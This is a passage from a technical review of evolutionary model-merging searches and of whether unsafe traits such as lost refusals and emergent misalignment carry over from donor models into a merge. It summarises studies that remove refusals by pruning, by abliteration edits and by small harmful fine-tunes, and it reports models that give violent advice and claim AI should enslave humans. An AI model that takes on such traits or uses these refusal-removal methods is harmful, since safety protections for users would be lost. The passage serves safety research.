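| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge with standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Search over weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The search over weights beat the standard recipe by almost 17 points with the same donors and merging rule, so the choice of coefficients matters a great deal. Fine-tuning the donors on the same 1,069 problems did less well, reaching 43.2% at best. The winning merge's three coefficients were similar and added up to nearly 2, so it amplified the donors' changes instead of averaging them. Shisa Gamma had by far the highest density.

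Selection also changed general Japanese ability, which was not part of the fitness score except that answers had to be in Japanese. The merge averaged 70.5 on tests of this ability, up from Shisa Gamma's 66.1, but it scored lower on JNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another (65.7 against 72.1).

Akiba and colleagues did not measure unsafe traits. They write that their merged models inherit the donor models' limitations, that some answers lacked logical coherence, and that the study did not cover alignment.

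Another of their experiments bears on whether a search discards material it does not need. They added donors irrelevant to the task, such as a biomedical model and an Arabic one. Accuracy fell from 50.0% with no such donors to 40.8% with eight. A perfect search would have set the eight donors' coefficients to zero and lost nothing. Either some of the useless material stayed in the winning merge, or the search tuned the useful coefficients badly because it had more coefficients to set.

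### M2N2: an archive, split points, competition and attraction

A year later, a second group at Sakana AI built M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), a search that looks much more like breeding (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025, *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*). M2N2 keeps an archive of actual models, initially the donors. In each step, it merges two models from the archive and adds the child if the child outperforms the worst model there.

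M2N2 treats a model's weights as one long list and merges two parents using a random mixing ratio and a random split point. It cuts the list at the split point and blends the parents' weights on each side with SLERP. If the ratio is 0.9, the child might be 90% parent A before the cut and 10% parent A after it, with parent B making up the rest. A child can later become a parent, and its own merge adds another cut, so boundaries accumulate, whereas a search with fixed layers has the same boundaries throughout.

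M2N2 also changes what a correct answer is worth. In an ordinary search, each problem that a model solves adds one point to its fitness. In M2N2, the models in the archive share a limited supply of points for each problem:

fitness of a model = Σ_j c_j · s_j / z_j

Here s_j is the model's score on problem j, z_j is the total score of all models in the archive on that problem, and c_j is the supply, which is 1 for problems scored as right or wrong. In an archive of 15, a problem that every model solves is worth 1/15 of a point to each. If only one model solves it, that model gets the whole point. A model that solves problems few others can solve may therefore stay in the archive even when its overall accuracy is poor.

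The last component, attraction, determines how M2N2 chooses parents. M2N2 picks the first parent according to fitness and the second for its success on problems where the first fails, giving extra weight to problems that few models can solve.

For their main test with language models, Abrantes and colleagues merged an older version of WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to act in simulated environments. Both came from Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They scored the merged models on accuracy on GSM8K and success in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product. Each method had 1,000 evaluations, and M2N2 had an archive of 15 models. They did not use random mutation, because it does not work well on large models. The search results are averages over three runs.

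| Model or method | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (donor) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (donor) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| M2N2 without split points | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 had the best average, 63.5 against 49.1 for CMA-ES. Abrantes and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES did badly because its fixed layer boundaries divide the weights in the wrong places. That can only explain a small part of the gap, since M2N2 still averaged 61.2 without split points. CMA-ES had 25 candidates per generation, so its 1,000 evaluations covered only 40 generations, which may have been too few to tune 32 coefficients.

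Despite its high average, the M2N2 merge kept only 54% of WizardMath's mathematics score, compared with 98% of AgentEvol's shopping score, even though the search was selecting for both. This can happen because a higher shopping score can offset a lower mathematics score in the average. If AgentEvol had an unsafe trait that blended as its shopping skill did, the merge would have kept the trait almost intact, whereas a trait in WizardMath that blended as its mathematics skill did might have lost nearly half its strength. The experiment did not test for either trait.

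Competition also affects how quickly the archive loses variety. The ordinary genetic algorithm soon filled its archive with near-copies of one solution, much as a strongly favoured mutation takes over a population. M2N2 kept a wider range of models for longer. This should weaken hitchhiking, because alternatives to the winner's weights remain available for later merges. But competition also protects any donor with a rare skill, along with everything else in its weights.

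### Cheaper searches

Scoring makes these searches computationally demanding. In *MERGE3*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate that the 1,000-merge search of Akiba and colleagues would take well over a month on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Their method cuts the computation needed for scoring about fifty-fold by using far fewer problems, only 20 in some runs.

Twenty answers say little about a model's accuracy. If it solves half of all problems, its score on a random 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,069 problems. Mencattini and colleagues reduce the error with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It puts the chance that model m solves problem i at

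1 / (1 + exp(−α_i·γ_m + β_i))

where γ_m lists the model's abilities, α_i describes which abilities the problem requires, and β_i is its difficulty. They measure the donors' abilities once, on the full set of problems, and assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The 20 answers then only have to determine the weights in that sum.

Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that interference between weights can break this assumption, but argue that it holds well enough for merges that improve on their donors. However, on Japanese mathematics, their search reached lower accuracy than a search that used all the problems. Using fewer problems also makes the scores noisier, so chance plays a larger part in which merge wins.

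The same research group released the method as part of a free library, described in *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025). The library offers 19 search algorithms and six merging methods, and its term for a recipe is "genotype". In a demonstration on Japanese mathematics, it ran 25 candidates for seven generations and scored them on 100 problems. In another, it merged models for Italian, English, German and Dutch, with a separate score for each language based on 20 questions.

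### What can separate from what

The comparison between merging and genetics is an analogy. It matches the parts as follows.

| Genetics | Merge search |
|---|---|
| A chromosome | The full list of weights in one merged model |
| A variant | A change that a donor made to some of the weights |
| The variant's frequency | The average coefficient of that change across candidates |
| Recombination | Giving different parts of a donor different coefficients |
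| Linkage disequilibrium | A correlation, across candidates, between the coefficients of two parts |
| Pleiotropy | The same weights producing both the skill and the unsafe trait |

A search with one coefficient per donor has complete linkage, as if the recombination rate c were zero. Akiba and colleagues' winning merge comes close to this. Its density setting controls DARE, which drops entries at random, so it preserves the skill over the trait, or the reverse, only by chance. The sign rule of TIES is a partial exception. It discards a donor's change wherever the other donors outweigh it in the opposite direction, which might remove more or less of the trait than of the skill.

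Several newer searches also merge each donor as a whole. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes its merging step as crossover, but the step multiplies each parent's task vector by a single coefficient, so it cannot keep some parts of the vector and drop others.

*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces random sampling with a small neural network that trains on pairs of losing and winning recipes and proposes new ones. The best merges from each round become the donors for the next. EvoGM had the best test score on five of eight benchmarks when searching for one task at a time.

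Those extra rounds do not allow more recombination. Suppose a donor's task vector is S + U, where S produces the skill and U the unsafe trait. Every merge in the first round contains some multiple of S + U, and so does every merge of those merges. The ratio of S to U therefore stays the same however many rounds the search runs. Jiang and colleagues warn that a merged model may inherit unsafe behaviours from its sources.

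With one coefficient per layer, recombination can happen at the boundaries between layers, so it can separate the skill from the trait only if they sit in different layers. Akiba and colleagues tried different coefficients for different groups of layers and saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data. A developer who cares only about the task score may therefore have little reason to use separate coefficients for different layers.

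The finer-grained searches differ in how freely they recombine. Abrantes and colleagues' layer-by-layer CMA-ES search, under standard settings, draws each layer's coefficient independently at the start, so layers have no linkage disequilibrium between them until selection or chance creates some. *Hyper-ES* (2026) searches over 960 layer-by-layer numbers with about 24 candidates per generation, but starts from a recipe that treats all layers alike.

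In *Sparsity-Aware Evolution for Model Merging*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapt M2N2 to compute each layer's mixing ratio from the parents' overall task scores and the layer's sparsity in each parent (sparse layers have many weights at or near zero). A parent's overall score is the same for every layer, so a high score increases its share of all of them, and the ratio varies between layers only because of differences in sparsity.

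M2N2's movable split points resemble crossover most closely. If the cut is equally likely to fall anywhere, the chance that it separates two weights is their distance apart in the list of weights divided by the list's length. For two weights in the same layer of a 32-layer model, that chance is at most about 3%. The cut makes no difference when the mixing ratio is 0.5, because both sides get the same blend. In another experiment, with image models, Abrantes and colleagues merged attention layers separately from the other components, which they compare to the grouping of DNA into chromosomes.

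M2N2's archive starts with whole donors, so every part of a donor is initially associated with every other part. With two donors, each also starts out much more common than a new mutation would, so recombination has less time to separate those parts. The formula from the genetics of sweeps, p0^(c/s), shows how much this could matter. At c/s = 0.2, a favoured variant keeps its original neighbour in 16% of copies if it starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, and in 87% if it starts at one half.

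The covariance matrix in CMA-ES plays a role similar to linkage disequilibrium, although CMA-ES has no chromosomes. Each generation, an old association in the matrix is multiplied by 1 − c₁ − c_μ, just as linkage disequilibrium, D, is multiplied by 1 − c, where c is the recombination rate. When the search tunes six numbers with nine candidates per generation, c₁ + c_μ is roughly 0.07 under standard settings, so an association that nothing renews halves in about nine generations.

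### A toy case

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of linkage. Suppose a donor has a useful skill and an unsafe trait, and a search blends the donor into a safe model with a single coefficient λ. The task score is 50 + 10λ, and the unsafe rate, the percentage of harmful requests the model answers, is 10 + 30λ. The search tries four merges.

| λ | Task score | Unsafe rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
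| 0.2 | 52 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 58 | 34 |

The mean unsafe rate is 25%. If the search keeps the two merges with the highest task scores, this rate rises to 31%, even though the search does not use it to select them. Price's covariance formula gives the same 6-point rise. The mean task score rises by only 2 points, from 55 to 57, because λ affects the unsafe rate three times as strongly as the task score.

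The unsafe trait itself does not determine where the search stops. If the search continues to the maximum λ of 1, it ends with a task score of 60 and an unsafe rate of 40%. If the task score peaks at λ = 0.6 instead, the search settles there, with an unsafe rate of 28%.

If the skill is in one block of layers and the trait is in another, the search can give them separate coefficients, λ_A and λ_B. The task score is then 50 + 10λ_A and the unsafe rate is 10 + 30λ_B. The four merges have the same values of λ_A as before, and the search assigns the same four values to λ_B in random order. The two winners are again the merges with the highest λ_A, but their unsafe rates can now be any of six equally likely pairs, with means of 19, 22, 25, 25, 28 and 31%. These average 25%, so selecting for task score no longer raises the unsafe rate on average.

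Chance still affects the result, and in a third of cases the mean unsafe rate rises anyway. Its standard deviation is 3.9 points with four merges. When the search keeps the best half of 40 merges, ten at each level of λ_B, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points because lucky and unlucky combinations mostly cancel out.

That reassuring result applies only to the mean. Biologists usually want to know what happened to a population, but a merge search returns one model. In the linked case, the top-scoring merge has an unsafe rate of 34%, above the winners' mean of 31%. In the unlinked case, the top-scoring merge is equally likely to have a rate of 16, 22, 28 or 34%, and a larger first generation does not narrow that range.

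CMA-ES also adds random drift over many generations. Suppose a search with nine candidates starts at σ = 1/6, and one coefficient has no effect on fitness. The new centre depends mostly on two or three candidates, so this coefficient's centre moves by about 0.1 in a random direction in a typical first generation. With the toy slope of 30, that changes the unsafe rate by 3 points. Ten such moves would partly cancel and typically produce a total change of 9 points, or less if σ shrinks during the search, as it usually does.

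A chance correlation between λ_A and λ_B can also restore part of the systematic rise in the unsafe rate. If the covariance matrix develops a correlation of 0.5 between them, candidates with a high λ_A tend to have a high λ_B, and selection for the skill raises the expected unsafe rate by 3 points, half the rise under complete linkage. The rise continues only while the correlation lasts.

### Where the analogy fails

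When only one of two parental chromosomes carries a gene variant, a child that receives one of the two inherits the variant in full or not at all. Merging two models in equal parts instead averages their coefficients, so 0.2 and 0.8 produce 0.5. If random pairs in a population are repeatedly merged this way, the variance of the coefficients halves each generation, soon leaving little variation for selection to act on.

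Blending can also make an unsafe trait fade without any selection against it. If a donor is merged in equal parts with a clean model, and the result is merged the same way with another clean model, and so on for five rounds, the donor's changes shrink to about 3% of their original size. Its skill shrinks at the same rate, however, so a search that selects for the skill will counteract both losses. The search over layers is closer to genetics in this respect, because it either includes a whole layer or leaves it out.

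Unlike in the toy case, real skills and traits often respond nonlinearly to λ. Akiba and colleagues' best donor solved 30% of the Japanese problems and their blend solved 52%, which no weighted average of the donors' scores could produce. An unsafe trait might likewise be stronger in the blend than in any donor, or disappear at a coefficient where the skill is still strong. For example, Zhou and Rodolà found that in mixtures with a benign adapter, broad misalignment faded before the narrow harmful behaviour did.

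How steeply the merged model's unsafe rate changes near the winning coefficient then matters more than the donor's own unsafe rate. Suppose the merged model's rate is 10% when λ is below 0.7 and 40% when λ is above it. A search that settles at 0.6 produces a fairly safe model, while one that settles at 0.8 produces a model as unsafe as the donor. The two models' toy task scores differ by 2 points.

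Merge searches also run for very few generations by the standards of population genetics. The monkeyflowers on the copper mine had up to 150 generations, while the library demonstration on Japanese mathematics had seven. If c is 0.03, 81% of an association remains after seven generations, so recombination hardly has time to separate a skill from a trait in the same layer. The search by Akiba and colleagues ran for 111 generations, but it used one coefficient per donor, which left almost nothing for recombination to separate.

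## Whether skills and unsafe traits share the same weights

Finer recombination helps a search only if the skill and the unsafe trait are linked rather than pleiotropic, meaning here that they depend on different parts of the donor's task vector. To check this, researchers can adapt a test that breeders use and look for an edit to the weights that removes either the skill or the trait but leaves the other.

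A "part" of a task vector can be a set of individual weights, a whole layer, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across many weights. Two directions can involve the same weights and still be separable, meaning that one can be changed without changing the other. Researchers have looked for separation at all of these levels, but most merge searches can adjust only donors or layers.

### Early findings, 2023 and 2024

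A model can easily lose its refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two chatbots that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, ordinary collections of instructions with helpful answers. They sent each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the percentage that received a 5.

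| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

One pass through the benign data was enough to make the models less safe. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data was far more efficient, with ten examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But the benign runs matter more for merging, because they show how a well-meaning developer can end up with a donor model that is both more useful and less safe.

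Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a model that learns to follow instructions more readily also follows harmful ones. Forgetting resembles linkage because the damage is incidental to the skill, while the conflict resembles pleiotropy.

Some of their results suggest that at least part of the damage is incidental. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse, even with the same training data. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. However, they did not measure whether these safer runs produced less useful models, and that measurement would distinguish the two explanations.

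A few months later, it looked as though safety might occupy a small region of its own. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, gave every weight W in two Llama-2 chat models an importance score,

|W · ∂L/∂W|

where L is the loss on a set of examples. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. They computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. In each row of each weight matrix, they took the weights that scored highest for refusals and struck out those that also scored highest for ordinary answers.

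Deleting the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, made the 7-billion-weight model comply with nearly every harmful request. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When Wei and colleagues skipped the subtraction and deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the refusals also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35%. Many of the weights that matter most for refusals therefore also matter for general ability, while a smaller set matters mainly for refusals. The weights important for refusals and those important for general ability overlapped less in the MLP layers, which process each word's representation separately, than in the attention layers, which move information between words.

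This edit removes the safety and keeps the skill. A merge search has the opposite problem. Its donor model has already lost its refusals, and the search needs to keep what training added without the damage it did. Another of their experiments is closer to this. They froze the top safety weights, then fine-tuned the model on a few Alpaca examples. Because frozen weights cannot change, the resulting task vector is zero at those weights.

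Freezing weights barely helped after training on 50 examples. The attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen, still 91% with almost half of all weights frozen, and 85% with two thirds frozen. With only ten training examples, freezing two thirds of the weights reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning opens new routes around the original safety mechanism. A donor can therefore lose its refusals through weights that this method would never have flagged.

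### The case for entanglement

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions instead of individual weights. Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model along a few special directions that span a "safety subspace". If that were true, a developer could fine-tune a model freely, then correct only the part of the update in this subspace.

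To construct it, they subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's. For each weight matrix the difference is another matrix, and a standard procedure, singular value decomposition, lists the directions in which it changes the layer's output, from largest to smallest. The first k of them form the columns of a matrix U, and the projection onto the subspace is P = U Uᵀ. Applied to a later fine-tuning update Δ, P keeps the part inside the subspace, and I − P keeps the rest. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update that lies inside:

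E = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. If Δ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, PΔ is (3, 0) and E is 9/25, or 0.36.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran the experiment on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They built a second version of each subspace from models trained only on safe responses, because ordinary alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions. They then fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers.

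The harmful update put no more of its energy in the subspace than the mathematics update did. It should have put more there if the subspace were specific to safety. For both updates, the share of energy in the subspace rose in proportion to k, just as it did for randomly chosen subspaces. But keeping only the part of the mathematics update that lay along the top directions preserved more mathematical skill than keeping a random part with the same energy, and keeping that part of the harmful update preserved more harmful behaviour. The directions seem to amplify whatever the model is learning.

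The experiment closest to a donor with both a skill and an unsafe trait used a training set of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. The resulting single update raised both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness, and removing the supposed safety directions from it lowered both. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate but preserved more mathematical skill.

Keeping only the top quarter of the directions in the mixed update preserved 46% of the gain in mathematics and 16% of the added harm in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In the model with seven billion, it preserved 14% of the gain and 39% of the harm. These percentages are rough, since the larger model's full gain was only seven points. But a real safety subspace should show the same pattern in every model, and these directions preserved more of the gain than the harm in the smaller model and more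 of the harm than the gain in the larger one.

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing the main directions of the different updates. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most, although one would expect the alignment and harmful updates to have the most in common because both change safety, in opposite directions. The analysis of individual layers found none in which safety and general learning could be separated, which is discouraging for a search that relies on layer coefficients.

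Two features of the design limit the conclusion. The projections did not first exclude the directions that the mathematics update also needs, a step that was decisive for Wei and colleagues. The mixed training also raised average harmfulness in the three Qwen models by only 0.5 to 0.7 on the five-point scale, which left little harm for any method to remove selectively.

### The case for separation

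Ma and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with nearly the same measure. Their "overlap" is also the share of a task vector's energy inside a safety subspace, but they derived the subspace from an "abliterated" model, one edited to delete the internal direction that triggers refusals. They subtracted the edited model's weights from the original's to isolate what the edit removed, then used the main directions of that difference as the subspace.

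A check on Qwen2.5-7B confirmed that the subspace matters for refusals. Removing its strongest direction from the model raised the attack success rate from 20% to 64%, but lowered accuracy only from 80% to 79% on school mathematics and from 74% to 73% on a general knowledge test. This separated refusals from skills much more cleanly than deleting 3% of the weights did.

Ma and colleagues then measured how much each donor's task vector overlapped with the subspace. The overlap was about 0.001 for mathematics on all three base models, and about the same for code, medicine, finance and law. For a model with refusal removed, it was 0.99. That high overlap mostly follows from the method, because the subspace was built from the same kind of edit. The code result is more informative, because they trained that donor themselves and did not use it to build the subspace.

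An overlap of 0.001 between the skill vectors and the refusal directions is roughly what chance would give. In a layer with 4,096 output dimensions, a random update puts about 0.0002 of its energy into any one direction and about 0.002 into any eight. This is good evidence that a model can learn mathematics or programming without relying on the part of the weights that such an edit changes.

The overlap is not a reliable safety test for donors, as two counterexamples show. The table gives the results of merging four donors into the same Qwen model, whose own attack success rate was 20%.

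| Donor | Overlap with the refusal subspace | Attack success rate after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.001 | 24 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.034 | 28 |
| Decensored by ordinary training | 0.001 | 47 |
| Refusal-removed by editing | 0.99 | 46 |

The decensored donor had lost its refusals through further training, not through a direct edit to its weights. Its merge was as unsafe as the edited donor's, but its overlap was the same as the code donor's. The Alpaca donor had almost thirty times the code donor's overlap but did only slightly more harm. Ma and colleagues conclude that the overlap measure reliably detects one way of removing refusals and misses others. Among six public abliterated models, overlap barely predicted how dangerous each was.

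A task vector can lie outside the estimated subspace and still damage refusals. The subspace describes one way to switch refusals off, and a network presumably has others. Refusal also depends on earlier layers detecting that a request is harmful. If training changes how those layers respond, the later refusal mechanism may not activate, even though its own directions are intact.

Even a small overlap can matter if the task vector is long. The overlap is a share of the vector's squared length, so an overlap of 0.001 corresponds to about 3% of its length. If a skill vector were 30 times as long as the edit that removed the refusals, the part of it inside the subspace would be about as long as the entire edit.

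The evidence is also incomplete for hitchhiking, because the mathematics and code donors did not have the unsafe trait. Finding that their vectors avoid the refusal subspace shows that a model can have the skill without the trait, but not how to separate the two in a model that has both. A breeder who finds copper-tolerant monkeyflowers without the lethal variant has the same problem, because knowing that a plant can have the tolerance alone does not explain how to separate the two in a plant that has both.

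### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how each group made its unsafe model. Ponkshe and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of harmful answers, which could change anything that made such answers more likely. Ma and colleagues edited theirs, which removed one narrow mechanism and little else. A trait installed by a precise edit is easy to locate, and a projection can then remove it.

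The reference subspaces differ too. The alignment update in the 2025 study comes from training that taught the model to refuse, follow instructions and write in a helpful style all at once. Even the safety-only version came from a base model that still had to learn how to answer questions. The main directions of such an update probably concern more than refusals. The edit isolates refusals much better, but it covers only one way to lose them.

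The studies agree on the case they share, models that lost their refusals through training. These include Ma and colleagues' decensored donor and Ponkshe and colleagues' harmful models. Projecting out the refusal subspace barely helped with the donor, and neither study's method could separate out harm that came from ordinary training.

That does not establish pleiotropy, because both groups tested only linear subspaces taken from a few particular updates, and another method might find a separation they missed. The most defensible reading is that separability depends on the donor's history. If someone removed the refusals with an edit after training the skill, the skill and the loss of refusals are merely linked. If both changes came from the same training run, nobody has yet shown a reliable way to separate them in the weights, and the results of Qi and colleagues suggest that how strongly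 they are tied varies with the training settings.

### Emergent misalignment as a shared trait

A donor might carry unsafe traits other than lost refusals, such as emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. Researchers first reported it in early 2025, and their fullest account is Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

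The model learned the task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give violent advice, praise Nazi ideology and assert that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. On a broader set of 48, GPT-4o's rate was only 6%.

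In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the effect comes from the intent that the answers imply. The effect also appeared in a raw pretrained model, so it does not depend on a developer's later alignment training.

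Models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal loss and emergent misalignment are therefore different traits. A donor model could pass a refusal test and still be misaligned, and showing that one trait can be separated from a skill is only weak evidence that the other can.

#### Small models and narrow adapters

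The original models were too large for most outside researchers to analyze. Turner and colleagues (2025) created smaller ones, called model organisms, a term from biology, by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, in models with as few as half a billion weights. The adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged came from this work.

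*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) uses such an adapter to test how robust the effect is. A rank-1 adapter adds b·(a·x) to a layer's output for an input x. The vector a measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, and b is the fixed direction in which the adapter pushes the output. The same pair of vectors produces both the narrow bad advice and the broad misalignment, much as one gene affects several traits in pleiotropy, so there is no second component that a merge could drop.

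Still, the two behaviours are not completely tied together. A merge can change the adapter's strength, and they may respond differently to that change, as Zhou and Rodolà found. A model can also learn the narrow harm without the broad kind. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work by Soligo and colleagues that found such solutions by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's answers. Ordinary training tends not to reach these solutions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run that learned the narrow task just as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They also found that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal signals in similar directions for training questions and for unrelated ones.

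In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful answers from one combination of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation) at a time, then tested it on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread readily from one topic to another, but less readily from one task to another, such as from tutoring to critique. Retraining on good answers from almost any combination brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. A well-behaved donor might conceivably have a similar effect in a merge, although adding a separately trained task vector is not the same as continuing the training.

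#### A persona that exists before the training

One possible explanation for why training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice has similar effects is that the model already represents a reckless or malicious speaker, and harmful training on any topic strengthens that representation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activations (the signals it computes while processing text) had to come from the description of the speaker.

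For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured this difference, out of 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces from different topics had a mean overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance. This overlap existed before the model received any harmful training.

Deleting this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while deleting a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the activations of the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Deleting the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, which again suggests that the bad advice and broad misalignment share a cause. It does not show that the deletion would also impair the learning of a useful medical skill.

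Merging operates on weights, where the results were much less encouraging. Nadaf blocked training from changing the weights along the same directions, and misalignment barely changed (26.6% against 26.7%). Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights after training also failed. In one of them, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so subtracting it had no more effect than subtracting a random component of the same size. All three edits used the same simple method to translate the directions from activations into weights, so a better translation might still succeed.

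Finished models show the common structure too. After Nadaf removed the component common to all fine-tuning, the activation shifts of the medical, financial and sports models had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, searched a smaller Qwen model for the components responsible, focusing on attention heads, the units within a layer that carry information from one word to another. They ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

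They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have computed. On nine test questions, the misalignment rate fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had little effect. Transplanting the signals of the three shared heads from one harmful model into another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred.

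The evidence comes from only a few questions and one base model. Haseeb and Tahir point out that a head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers, so their results show where the harmful signal passes, but not necessarily which weights the training changed.

#### What it means for a merge of several donors

If this picture is right, donors trained on quite different harmful data may carry the same trait. Suppose the medical donor's task vector is C + M and the financial donor's is C + F, where C is common to both and causes broad misalignment, while M and F are specific to their topics. Averaging them gives C + ½M + ½F, which halves each topic-specific part but leaves C at full strength. Averaging either donor with a clean one would halve C as well. A search that mixes donors from several fields could therefore concentrate the trait they share.

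Nadaf added together four adapters that had each learned harmful answers on a different topic. The combined adapter raised the probability of misaligned answers by less than three of the four adapters did on their own. Similar activation shifts can come from different changes to the weights, and those changes may interfere when a merge adds them. Donors with shared structure can therefore reinforce one another, but will not necessarily do so.

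### Which separations a merge search could make

Linkage and pleiotropy have the same effect in a search with one coefficient per donor. In a search with layer coefficients, the effect depends on whether the skill and the trait are in different layers.

For refusals, the evidence suggests that skills and unsafe traits often do not share the same weights. Ma and colleagues compared a repair that removes only the refusal directions with one that discards whole layers of the task vector wherever those directions dominate. The two gave the same results on their refusal-removed donor, because the edit that removed refusals had affected its layers about equally. If such a donor also had a skill, every layer would contain some of the trait, and turning down a layer would weaken both the skill and the trait. Wei and colleagues' results cannot settle where safety lies, because their method selects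 candidate weights from every row of every matrix and would spread them across the model even if one layer mattered most.

Emergent misalignment may be more localised. In each of Haseeb and Tahir's models, the five top-ranked attention heads all lay between the 18th and 23rd of 36 layers, and reverting them changed the model's score by at most one answer on a set of only 30 mathematics questions. This hints that a layer-wise search could reduce the trait without losing an unrelated skill. However, the ranking covered only attention heads in the first 23 layers, so it left out any contribution from later layers or other components.

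A direct test would start with a donor that has a useful skill and a trait acquired in training, vary its merge coefficients layer by layer, and look for merges with the skill but not the trait. These studies instead deleted, froze, projected or replaced parts of a model. Most of these edits are finer than changing a layer's coefficient, so an actual search may still fail to separate a skill and a trait that are separable in principle.

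## What happens to an unsafe trait when models are mixed in fixed proportions

A search blends a donor's traits with those of other donors and favours some blends over others. To study blending alone, researchers choose the proportions themselves, so any change in a trait comes from blending rather than selection.

### Early evidence from small models

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed that averaging preserves what the donors share and tends to erase what only one of them has. They trained copies of BERT, a small language model that was already old by then, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They also taught each copy a false shortcut, such as giving a fixed answer whenever a certain made-up word appeared.

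An equal average of two copies with different shortcuts still judged reviews well but had largely lost both shortcuts. When two copies shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, their average kept the shared one, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the others. An average of six copies with six different shortcuts lost nearly all of them and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did.

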